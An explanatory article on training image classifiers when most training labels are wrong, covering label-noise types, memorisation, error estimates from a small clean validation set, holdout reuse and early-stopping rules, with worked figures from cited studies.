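# Using a small clean validation set when most training labels are wrong

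## What is the problem when most training labels are wrong?

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples that come with answers, called labels. If the task is sorting photographs, each example is an image and its label is the name of a class, such as "cat" or "truck". Large models need many examples, and correct labels are expensive because someone competent has to look at every image. Cheap labels are plentiful but often wrong. A common compromise is to train on a large set of cheaply labelled examples and pay to have a small set, called the clean set, carefully checked.

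*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) lists some cheap sources of labels: search-engine results, tags on social media images, labels assigned by another program, and a single annotator per image. Clothing1M, a dataset of about a million pictures from shopping websites, shows how errors get in. Its makers searched the text around each picture for fourteen garment names and, if exactly one appeared, used it as the label. A shirt would be labelled a windbreaker if its caption mentioned only the windbreaker it goes well with. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (Li and Zhu, 2024) estimates that 38.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

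Human labellers paid by the task also make mistakes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, relabel the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The base pay was three cents for ten images. Individual workers got about 18% of the labels wrong, and a majority vote among three workers reduced that to 9%.

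None of these datasets has mostly wrong labels. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) names two situations that could make most labels wrong: a very large number of classes, and data poisoning, where an attacker deliberately inserts or alters training examples. The very high noise rates in the research literature mostly come from researchers deliberately corrupting well-labelled datasets so that they know exactly which labels are wrong.

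### The setting

Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 from each of ten classes, like CIFAR-10's. The noise rate, the fraction of labels that are wrong, is 80%, so 40,000 images have wrong labels and 10,000 have correct ones. There is also a separate clean set of 1,000 images, 100 per class, whose labels have been checked. The training set has ten times as many correct labels as the clean set, but we know which labels are correct only in the clean set.

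The model is a neural network, a function with a large number of adjustable weights, $w$. Given an image, it returns ten probabilities, one per class, and its prediction is the class with the highest. The loss is a number that measures how badly the probabilities fit the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled class: 0.11 if the network gave that class 90%, 2.3 if it gave it 10%. Training lowers the average loss by many small gradient steps. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and each step moves the weights a little the other way, as *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (2017) sets out:

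$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla L(w_t)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of images, and one pass through all 50,000 is an epoch. A wrong label enters the formula in the same way as a right one.

The aim is a low generalisation error, the share of wrong predictions on new images of the same kind, judged against correct labels. (Some papers use the term differently. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the gap between training error and test error.) To estimate this error and act on the estimate, practitioners split their data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set. They use a validation set, held out from ordinary training, to make choices such as how long to train. Once they have made all their choices, they measure the error a single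 time on a test set. If the 1,000 checked images are held out, they form a clean validation set, and the test set is a further batch of clean images.

When most training labels are wrong, accuracy on them is no substitute for accuracy on clean labels, because a worse classifier can score higher. In the running example, a perfect classifier would agree with only 20% of the training labels, while a network that had memorized all 50,000 would agree with 100% of them.

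Neural networks do memorize labels on this scale. Zhang and colleagues replaced every CIFAR-10 label with a random one, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn, and trained standard networks as usual. An Inception network, a common image classifier, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on the test set, about the same as guessing. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 categories, training accuracy on random labels was 95.2%.

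### Kinds of label error

A noise matrix describes the errors class by class. It has a row for each correct class and a column for each observed label, and the entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an image of class $i$ carries label $j$. Each row adds up to 1. An invented case with three classes:

| Correct class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
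| Dog | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Ship | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The diagonal holds the correct labels. If the classes are equally common, the noise rate is the average of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, or 30%.

Uniform noise spreads the errors equally over all the wrong classes. With $K$ classes and noise rate $\varepsilon$, every diagonal entry is $1-\varepsilon$ and every other entry is $\varepsilon/(K-1)$. For ten classes and a noise rate of 80%, the diagonal entries are 0.20 and the others are about 0.089.

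Flip noise sends a class's errors mostly to one other class. At 80%, the cat row would have 0.20 under "cat", 0.80 under "dog" and zeros elsewhere. Researchers usually choose pairs that people confuse, and *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes this noise as harder than uniform noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible. The crowd labels that Wei and colleagues collected look like a mix of flip and uniform noise. Annotators confused trucks and automobiles in roughly 25–30% of cases, and the other classes got a small number of errors, spread fairly evenly.

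Instance-dependent noise varies with the individual image as well as its class. Suppose half the trucks are blurry and get the label "automobile" 55% of the time, while the other half are sharp and get it 5% of the time. The matrix entry is the average, 30%, which doesn't match either group. Wei and colleagues tested their crowd labels statistically and concluded that the errors depended on the image, so a single matrix is a simplification for human labels, though it may still be useful.

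An attacker can make the matrix almost meaningless. For example, an attacker who wants trucks with a certain logo to be classified as automobiles could relabel the 500 training trucks that have it. In an otherwise clean set of 50,000 examples, that is a noise rate of 1%. The matrix would show that 10% of trucks are labelled "automobile", but not that every truck with the logo is mislabelled.

Reported noise rates in this literature can be too high, because there are two ways to corrupt a label "uniformly". The new label can be drawn from only the nine wrong classes or from all ten. When it is drawn from all ten, about one redrawn label in ten is correct, but many papers still count it as noise. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives the true noise rate as $p(K-1)/K$ on average when a fraction $p$ of the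 labels is redrawn from all $K$ classes. A reported 80% is then 72%, which leaves 14,000 correct labels in the running example instead of 10,000 and makes the problem much easier.

Zhang and colleagues redraw corrupted labels from all classes, as do Hendrycks and colleagues for their uniform corruption. Li and colleagues do the same in their main experiments and separately report the stricter version, which excludes the correct label. The survey by Li and Zhu names both variants but gives the formula $\tau/(c-1)$ for each, although it fits only the stricter one. At 100% corruption, labels redrawn from all ten classes carry no information, whereas labels that are all guaranteed wrong still rule out one class per image. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on handwritten digits with every label wrong, and its test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because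 it had learned which answers to avoid.

Corruption levels are even harder to compare when an image can have several labels at once. Most possible labels are absent from any given image, so a swap often exchanges one absent label for another and changes nothing. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (2024) finds that the corruption levels reported in this setting cannot be compared directly across studies.

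### Wrong majority and wrong plurality

With ten classes and uniform noise, a model can still learn the correct classes when more than half the labels are wrong. Of the 5,000 cats in the running example, 1,000 are labeled "cat" and the other 4,000 are spread over nine wrong labels, about 444 each. "Cat" is still more than twice as common as any other label, so a model that learns the most frequent label for images that look like these will predict "cat".

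Wrong labels become dangerous when one particular wrong label is more common than the correct one (a wrong plurality). Under uniform noise, which spreads errors evenly over the other classes, this cannot happen, sampling luck aside, until the noise rate passes $1 - 1/K$ for $K$ classes, or 90% for ten classes. With two classes the threshold is 50%, so any wrong majority is also a wrong plurality. If 60% of labels are wrong, 600 of 1,000 cats are labelled as dogs, and a model that fits the pattern well will call cats dogs. Flip noise has a 50% threshold for any number of classes, because all the errors go to one other class. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) derives the same two thresholds for a family of losses designed to tolerate noise. Results on learning from noisy labels generally depend on the correct label being the most common, which *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive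 Learning* (2023) describes as the usual assumption that the true label is the dominating class. Experiments support this, at least for random errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found that networks coped as long as the correct label remained the most likely by a small margin.

Past the threshold, more noisy data does not help. A two-class dataset with 60% of its labels wrong is identical to one with the class names swapped and 40% wrong. No analysis of the noisy labels can tell the two cases apart, but checking a few images can, which is perhaps the strongest reason to have a clean set.

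The most common label for a class can be wrong even when most labels in the dataset are right. When Wei and colleagues had workers relabel CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, about 40% of the labels were wrong, but for "pine tree", "shrew" and "streetcar" the most common label was incorrect. The same can happen within part of a class. In the invented truck example, most blurry trucks are labelled as automobiles, although most trucks overall are labelled as trucks. An overall noise rate, or even a full noise matrix, can therefore look harmless when the most common label is wrong for some groups of examples.

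### Memorisation, and why it tends to come late

A network memorises when it fits the wrong labels of individual training examples. This lowers the training loss but does not help on new images. Baygorrea and Gomes measure memorisation as the share of mislabelled training images for which the network predicts the image's wrong label, corrected for chance matches.

Networks that can memorise every training label often learn useful patterns first. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels on two image datasets. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted their training labels, then fell.

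The cross-entropy gradient explains much of this. Each image pushes the score of its labelled class up by one minus that class's probability, and pushes every other class's score down by that class's probability. Early in training, all ten probabilities are near 0.1. Of the 5,000 cats, the 1,000 labelled "cat" push the "cat" score up by 0.9 each and the other 4,000 push it down by 0.1 each, a net push of +500. About 444 cats are labelled "dog", so the net push on the "dog" score is 444 × 0.9 − 4,556 × 0.1, or about −56, and the result is about the same for the other wrong classes. The errors largely cancel, and the features the cats share move the network towards "cat".

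That shared push stops when the predicted probability of "cat" reaches 0.20, its actual frequency among the labels. The prediction is already correct by then, because every other class has a probability of 0.089, but the average loss has only fallen from 2.30 to 2.26. The remaining reduction, more than 98% of the total possible, can come only from memorising individual images, and gradient descent will go on to do that if nothing stops it.

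*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two phases occur even in a simple linear model that separates two clusters of points. Correctly labelled examples dominate the gradient at first, but their contribution shrinks as the model learns them, and the wrongly labelled ones then dominate. The proof supports the account above, but it randomly reassigns labels between two classes in a way that leaves fewer than half of them wrong, so it does not cover datasets where most labels are wrong.

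Networks don't always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) did find that order in small language models trained on four-digit addition with 5% false sums. The models first gave the correct answers to nearly all the falsified sums and only later switched to the false ones. *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found the reverse in small networks trained on modular arithmetic (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face), using the whole training set for every gradient step. Accuracy on the wrong labels rose slightly earlier than accuracy on the right ones, and a small network trained on handwritten digits behaved the same way. The arithmetic networks had still learned the rule. At 80% noise, filtering each neuron's weights down to their dominant frequency recovered near-perfect test accuracy from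 a network whose raw outputs were badly corrupted.

Flip noise weakens the head start for a different reason. If 40% of cats are labelled "dog", the errors form a consistent pattern, which a network can learn as easily as the correct labels. Li and colleagues report that their networks quickly overfitted to this noise during a ten-epoch warm-up, and that most training examples, whether correctly labelled or not, ended up with a loss near zero.

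A network trained on the 50,000 images may therefore generalise well partway through training and badly by the end, even though the training loss falls throughout. The simplest use of the 1,000 checked images is to estimate generalisation error from the share of them that the network gets wrong. Repeating this measurement during training shows when to stop. The checked images can also be used to weight the training examples so that suspect ones count less in the loss, to estimate the noise matrix and correct for the label errors, or to select which examples to keep. Once they have helped to choose the weights or the stopping point, the network's error on them tends to be lower than its error on new images, so an unbiased final estimate needs a separate test set.

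## How accurate is an error estimate from a small clean set?

Suppose training has finished and the network is fixed, with an unknown generalisation error $e$. If the clean images are independent draws from the same distribution as new images, the network gets each one wrong with probability $e$. The number of mistakes $M$ on $n$ clean images then has expected value $ne$, so the observed error $\hat e = M/n$ is an unbiased estimate, meaning that it equals $e$ on average.

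This argument doesn't depend on the training labels. They could all be wrong, or an attacker could have written them, and the network might then be terrible, but its error on the clean images would still be an unbiased estimate of its true error. The model does have to be independent of the held-out examples, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. This condition holds as long as the 1,000 checked images had no influence on the network.

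### Margins of error

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. The number of mistakes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and the typical distance between $\hat e$ and $e$ is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}$$

In practice, we use the observed error for $e$. At 20% observed error, the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 images and about 1.3 points for 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

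A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of samples. The textbook formula, $\hat e \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}$, approximates the binomial distribution with a normal distribution. This approximation fails when there are few examples or few mistakes. If a network makes no mistakes on ten images, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten images can't rule out a nonzero error rate. The interval can also be too narrow with more examples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports a case with 100 examples where nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

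Hoeffding's bound avoids the approximation. For any fixed model and any true error,

$$\Pr\left(|\hat e - e| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40)/(2n)}$, which is 13.6 points for 100 images and 4.3 points for 1,000. These margins are wide, partly because they don't depend on the observed error. The estimate varies less for a model with 20% error than for one with 50%, but Hoeffding's margin is the same for both.

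The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial probabilities directly. Suppose the network makes 20 mistakes on 100 images. The lower end of the interval is the true error at which 20 or more mistakes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the true error at which 20 or fewer would. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true error, but it is often a little wider than necessary. The Wilson interval is usually narrower, but its coverage can fall below 95%. It contains every candidate error rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated at the candidate rate.

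| 95% interval | 20 mistakes on 100 images | 200 mistakes on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 12.2–27.8% | 17.5–22.5% |
| Wilson | 13.3–28.9% | 17.6–22.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 12.7–29.2% | 17.6–22.6% |
| Hoeffding | 6.4–33.6% | 15.7–24.3% |

With 1,000 images, the first three methods hardly differ. For smaller sets, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) largely agrees. In its tests on synthetic right-or-wrong data, the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, scored best. Hoeffding's bound is the loosest of the four, but its simple formula is easy to extend to many models.

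All of these intervals are valid only if $n$ was fixed in advance. Checking labels until the interval looks narrow enough, or until the result looks good, breaks the 95% guarantee. *CELEUS* (2026) avoids this problem for a fixed pool of examples. For each candidate error rate, it keeps an e-process, which is a running measure of the evidence against that rate. The interval consists of the rates not yet ruled out. These intervals hold at every round simultaneously, so labelling can stop as soon as they are precise enough.

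### Small groups

The margins above apply to the overall error. In the running example each class has only 100 clean images, so the error on cats alone has a standard error of about 4 points, compared with 1.3 for the overall error. A clean set of 100 images has only ten per class, which makes it nearly useless for judging individual classes. Two mistakes out of ten give a Clopper–Pearson interval of 2.5% to 55.6%, and even zero mistakes out of ten is compatible with a true error of 30%.

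Choosing exactly 100 images per class also gives every class an equal share of the clean set. If half of all new images are cats, the plain average error over the clean set doesn't estimate the error on new images. Each class's error should instead be weighted by that class's share of new images.

Groups that nobody thought to label are harder to deal with. In the earlier example, an attacker relabelled the 500 training trucks with a certain logo, 1% of the dataset. A random clean set of 1,000 would include about ten such trucks. If the network got all of them wrong, its overall error would rise by one percentage point, which is less than the standard error. A small clean set can therefore estimate average error accurately without revealing the attack.

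### Choosing among many models

Practitioners rarely evaluate a single model. They compare different learning rates, noise-handling methods and stopping points, and keep whichever does best on the clean set. Suppose there are $K$ models, all trained without the clean set. The chance that at least one of the $K$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, set out,

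$$\Pr\left(\text{some } |\hat e_k - e_k| > \varepsilon\right) \le 2K\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

For 95% confidence, this gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(40K)/(2n)}$. With 1,000 images, the margin is 4.3 points for a single model and 6.4 points for 100 models. It rises to just 8.0 points for 10,000 models, because $K$ enters through a logarithm. With 100 models and 100 images, the margin is 20.4 points.

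The wider margin is needed because the best model's low measured error is partly luck. Suppose 100 models all have a true error of 20% and make their mistakes independently. On 100 clean images, each makes 20 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 4, but the best of them will make only about 10 or 11. If it makes 10, its measured error is 10%, and the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is 4.9% to 17.6%, which excludes the true error. With 1,000 images, the best model's measured error would be about 17%, which is still too low but much closer to the true error.

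Real models' mistakes are correlated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) measures how often two models are both right or both wrong on the same image. Across 66 ImageNet classifiers, the average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. If two models fail on the same images, an easy clean set makes both look better than they are but changes the gap between them little, because that gap depends only on the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

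This should also help when the models are checkpoints (saved copies of a network from different points in training). Suppose the 100 models with 20% error are checkpoints, and any two of them match in this sense on 95% of images. A normal approximation puts the lowest measured error on 100 images at roughly 16%, so the optimism shrinks from about 9 points to 4. Mania and colleagues found high similarity among 1,235 checkpoints from a random search on CIFAR-10, though they kept only checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy. When most labels are wrong, checkpoints from before and after memorisation probably differ more than those did.

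Similar models are also easier to compare. A paired test compares them image by image, which removes the variation they share. If two models have equal true error and match on 95% of 1,000 images, the difference between their observed errors has a standard error of 0.7 points. For independent models with 20% error, it would be 1.8 points.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large body of benchmark data on automated searches for training settings, looking for cases where choosing settings with a better validation score had led to a worse model. These cases were more common than people had assumed. The harm was usually mild but occasionally severe.

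### Reusing the clean set

The union bound assumes that the list of models is fixed before anyone looks at the clean set. In practice, people usually train a model, see its score, change something and train another, so the later models depend on the clean images through the earlier scores. This adaptive reuse can make the error estimate far less accurate than choosing from a fixed list would.

Blum and Hardt give an attack that shows how repeated submissions can make an error estimate too low. In a two-class problem with hidden labels, the attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score better than 50%, and submits their majority vote. The vote combines the kept lists' small advantages on those labels, so its measured accuracy exceeds chance by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{k/n}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ labels. With 1,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the final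 vote has an apparent error of about 29% and a true error of 50%. For the same number of models fixed in advance, the union bound on the gap between apparent and true error is only 7.3 points.

Ordinary-looking tuning can unintentionally overfit to held-out data. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input variables, all pure noise. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and was large enough on both, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the variables were unrelated to the labels.

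Their remedy, Thresholdout, is an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training and held-out sets. If the two are close, it returns the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, it stops answering. In the simulation above, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

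Two things limit the use of Thresholdout here. First, it relies on the training figure usually being about right. When 80% of the training labels are wrong, a good network's accuracy on them is far from its accuracy on clean labels, so nearly every question would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that this figure could instead come from another source, such as a second clean set, but that requires more checked labels. Second, their theorem, taken literally, needs about 1.4 million held-out examples to answer 100 questions to within 10 points at 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. They say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their own simulation used looser settings, but claiming a proven guarantee with 1,000 images would still be unjustified.

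The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method for competition leaderboards, is simpler. It announces a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Competitors therefore don't see small lucky gains and can't build on them. In a version that needs no tuning, the margin is one standard error of the paired difference between the submission and the previous best. With 4,000 labels, a form of the majority-vote attack adapted to exploit the Ladder biased its scores only slightly, but quickly made a conventional leaderboard's scores far too good.

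The proven bound on the Ladder's error is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 23 percentage points for 100 models and 1,000 images, so this guarantee is weak too. But the rule takes no extra work, and anyone who replaces a saved model only after a clear improvement is more or less following it. Blum and Hardt suggest that this habit may explain why reuse often does little harm. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, their method produced nearly the same ranking as the organiser's, and there was little overfitting to correct.

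### When the clean set steers training

Some methods compute the gradient of the loss on the clean images at every training step and use it to decide how much each noisy example should count. The network never trains directly on the clean images, but they affect every update to its weights, so its error on them is closer to a training error than to an independent measurement.

A description-length argument, also from Dwork and colleagues, shows how large the difference is. If only $b$ bits of information about the clean set influenced the final model, training could have produced at most $2^b$ models, and the union bound applies with $K = 2^b$. Choosing one of 1,024 existing checkpoints uses 10 bits, which gives a margin of 7.3 points with 1,000 images. At 100 bits the margin is 19 points, and at 1,000 bits it is 59, which is too wide to be useful. A gradient usually contains millions of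 numbers of 16 or 32 bits each. The labels of 1,000 images in ten classes contain at most about 3,300 bits, so a single gradient could in principle reveal all of them.

This is a worst case, and a method that uses clean gradients doesn't necessarily memorise the clean set. But its score on that set can't show whether it has. Finding out requires a test set that wasn't used to weight the training examples, decide when to stop training or choose the method.

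Setting aside clean labels for testing leaves fewer for everything else. If only 1,000 images have been checked and 500 are kept for testing, 500 remain to guide training. For a model with a 20% error rate, the standard error of the final estimate is then 1.8 points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 were used for testing. Published experiments mostly avoid this trade-off because benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 come with 10,000 clean test images, which give a standard error of 0.4 points at the same error rate.

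### Prediction-powered inference

One way to stretch a few clean labels is to combine them with cheap guesses about many more images. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, do this without assuming that the guesses are any good. Let $Y$ be 1 if the network gets an image wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $F$ be a guess at $Y$ that needs no correct label. One choice is one minus the network's own confidence in its answer. With $n$ clean images and $N$ unlabelled ones, the estimate is

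$$\hat e_{\text{PP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i)$$

The first term is the average guess on the large set. The second uses the clean set to measure how far off the guesses are and corrects for it. Suppose the network's confidence implies an error of 12% on 20,000 unlabelled images. On the clean images it implies 11.5%, but the network gets 20% of them wrong. The correction is 8.5 points, so the estimated error on the large set is 20.5%.

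This estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the guesses are. Its variance is $\sigma^2_{Y-F}/n + \sigma^2_F/N$, where $\sigma^2_{Y-F}$ is the variance of the guessing error and $\sigma^2_F$ is the variance of the guesses. If the guesses track the real mistakes, the first term is smaller than the variance of an estimate from the clean labels alone. The second term is negligible when $N$ is large.

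In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested this on five standard ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier's confidence as the guess. It helped as much as having about 50% more labels. In the running example, that would cut the standard error from 1.3 points to about 1.0.

The method assumes that the clean and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, and that the guessing rule is independent of both. The 50,000 training images can't serve as the unlabelled set, because a network that has memorised their labels will be far too confident on them. A practitioner would have to keep some images out of training, though their labels needn't be checked. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a variant for cases where no good guessing rule exists and the clean labels have to train one as well. It makes fuller use of the labels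 than splitting them in two.

Heavy label noise also weakens the guesses. As the first section showed, a network that has learned the pattern under 80% uniform noise gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.20. If its confidence is similar on every image, it says little about where the mistakes are. Another possible guess is whether the network disagrees with an image's noisy label. Under 80% uniform noise and a true error of 20%, the correlation between that disagreement and a real mistake is only 0.12, and using it would reduce the variance by less than 2%. (Estimating accuracy from noisy labels alone is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

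Poor guesses can make the estimate worse. To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the guesses by a factor $\lambda$, which shrinks towards zero when they are uninformative. Its abstract states that the resulting intervals always improve on those from the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is true only in the limit of many labels. The method has to estimate $\lambda$ from the few clean labels, and errors in that estimate add variance. For normally distributed data and $n$ clean labels, the method helps only if the correlation between guesses and truth exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000.

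The reported uncertainty can also be wrong. On a protein dataset where the correlation was 0.81, Mani and colleagues found that with 20 labels, intervals from the standard version contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. A safer version uses one half of the clean set to choose $\lambda$ for the other half, then swaps them and averages the results. The method is worth using with a clean set of 1,000 and a reasonably informative guess, but it is risky with 20 labels, when help is most needed. The overview in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) likewise describes the savings as depending on both the label budget and the quality of the guesses.

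When there are many models to evaluate, the results for one can also improve the error estimates for the others. *CollabEval* (2026) relies on the fact that models tend to succeed and fail on the same examples. When only a small fraction of the scores was available, its intervals were on average over 20% narrower than the baseline's, roughly the same improvement as 50% more labels would give.

### Bounding error with random labels

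*RATT* ("randomly assign, train and track"; Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) needs no held-out labels. It adds unlabelled examples with randomly chosen labels to a clean training set and trains a network on the mixture. With two classes, about half of the random labels will be wrong. A network that has learned the real pattern without memorising will disagree with those, so its error on the randomly labelled examples will be close to 50%. If it has memorised the random labels, that error will be close to zero.

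Training on a wrong label can only make the network more likely to agree with it, or so the argument assumes. The network should therefore disagree with wrong labels on new examples at least as often as it does on the training examples. With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong label means being right. For $n$ clean and $m$ randomly labelled training examples, this leads to a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

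$$e \le \hat e_{\text{clean}} + 1 - 2\hat e_{\text{random}} + \left(\sqrt{2}\,\hat e_{\text{random}} + 2 + \frac{m}{2n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{m}}$$

Suppose a network has 2% error on 50,000 clean training examples and 46% on 10,000 randomly labelled ones. The first three terms add up to 10%. The last term, which allows for sampling error, adds 5 percentage points at 90% confidence.

Garg and colleagues prove the bound for classifiers that exactly minimise the number of training mistakes, and a similar one for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks they have to assume the step about wrong labels, although none of their experiments violated the bound. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, the main terms gave an accuracy of at least 76.4% for a standard image network, whose measured accuracy was 88.9%. Subtracting the 30.7-point allowance for sampling error reduced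 the guarantee to about 46%.

RATT also requires the original training labels to be clean. If 80% of them are wrong, the bound still holds, but it limits how often the network will disagree with new, equally noisy labels, not how often it will be wrong. Training on only the 1,000 checked images plus 200 randomly labelled ones would avoid this problem, but the allowance for sampling error would then be about 38 percentage points, even with two classes. Holding out the same 1,000 images and counting the network's mistakes on them gives a margin of 4.3 points at a higher confidence level.

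## When should training stop, and can noisy labels decide it?

Early stopping with a clean validation set takes a few lines of code. After each epoch, the program measures the network's accuracy on the 1,000 checked images and saves a copy of the weights if the accuracy is the best so far. When accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience, training stops and the program returns the saved copy. Choosing an epoch this way hardly overfits the clean set, because a choice among 200 epochs carries less than 8 bits of information about the set.

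Accuracy is usually a better guide than loss for deciding when to stop training. A network that has learned the pattern of the labels under 80% uniform noise gives the correct class a probability of only about 0.20. It can classify every clean image correctly and still have a loss of 1.61, and that loss could fall just because the network became more confident.

### The cost of stopping late

Baygorrea and Gomes measured what happens without early stopping. They trained a small network with two hidden layers for 200 epochs on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The noise was uniform and always replaced the correct label with a wrong one. They ran the experiment with ten random seeds at each noise rate.

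| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best (average) | Test accuracy after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 109 | 98.5% |
| 20% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 20.0% |

With clean labels, the stopping point made almost no difference. At 80% noise, stopping around the third epoch gave 86.3% accuracy, while training to the end gave 20.0%.

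The final accuracies are close to the share of correct training labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) predicts this for a network that has enough data to learn the classes but still fits every noisy label. Such a network mislabels new images at roughly the rates in the noise matrix, so its accuracy is about one minus the noise rate.

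Test accuracy peaked before the network had memorised many of the wrong labels. With 80% noise, the network still predicted the correct class for 83% of the wrongly labelled training images at epoch 5. It didn't fit a tenth of the wrong labels until about epoch 10, when test accuracy was past its peak. Because the peak comes so early, checking once per epoch locates it only roughly. Testing 1,000 images several times an epoch would take little compute.

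### Stopping rules compared

Baygorrea and Gomes also compared ways to choose the stopping epoch without clean labels. They used half of the 10,000 test images for validation and the other half to measure how much worse each rule's chosen epoch performed than the best epoch.

For noisy validation, they corrupted the labels of 5,000, 1,000 or 500 validation images in the same way as the training labels and chose the epoch with the highest validation accuracy. They also tested Label Wave, which decides when to stop based on how often the network changes its predictions on the training images (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025, *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*). A third rule stopped when the training loss levelled off. A fourth, their own, stopped at the peak of "statistical complexity", which is low when predictions are either very unsure or very confident and high in between.

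| Stopping rule (points of accuracy lost) | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final epoch | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Training loss levels off | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Peak complexity | 0.2 | 0.4 | 31.0 | 60.0 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
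| Label Wave, no smoothing | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Label Wave, three-epoch smoothing | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Noisy validation worked remarkably well. At 80% noise, about 400 of the 500 labels were wrong, yet they were enough to get within four points of the best epoch. The complexity rule was excellent up to 40% noise but nearly useless at 80%, and a practitioner without held-out labels would not have noticed the failure. It is therefore risky to rely on a rule that nobody has checked at the relevant noise rate.

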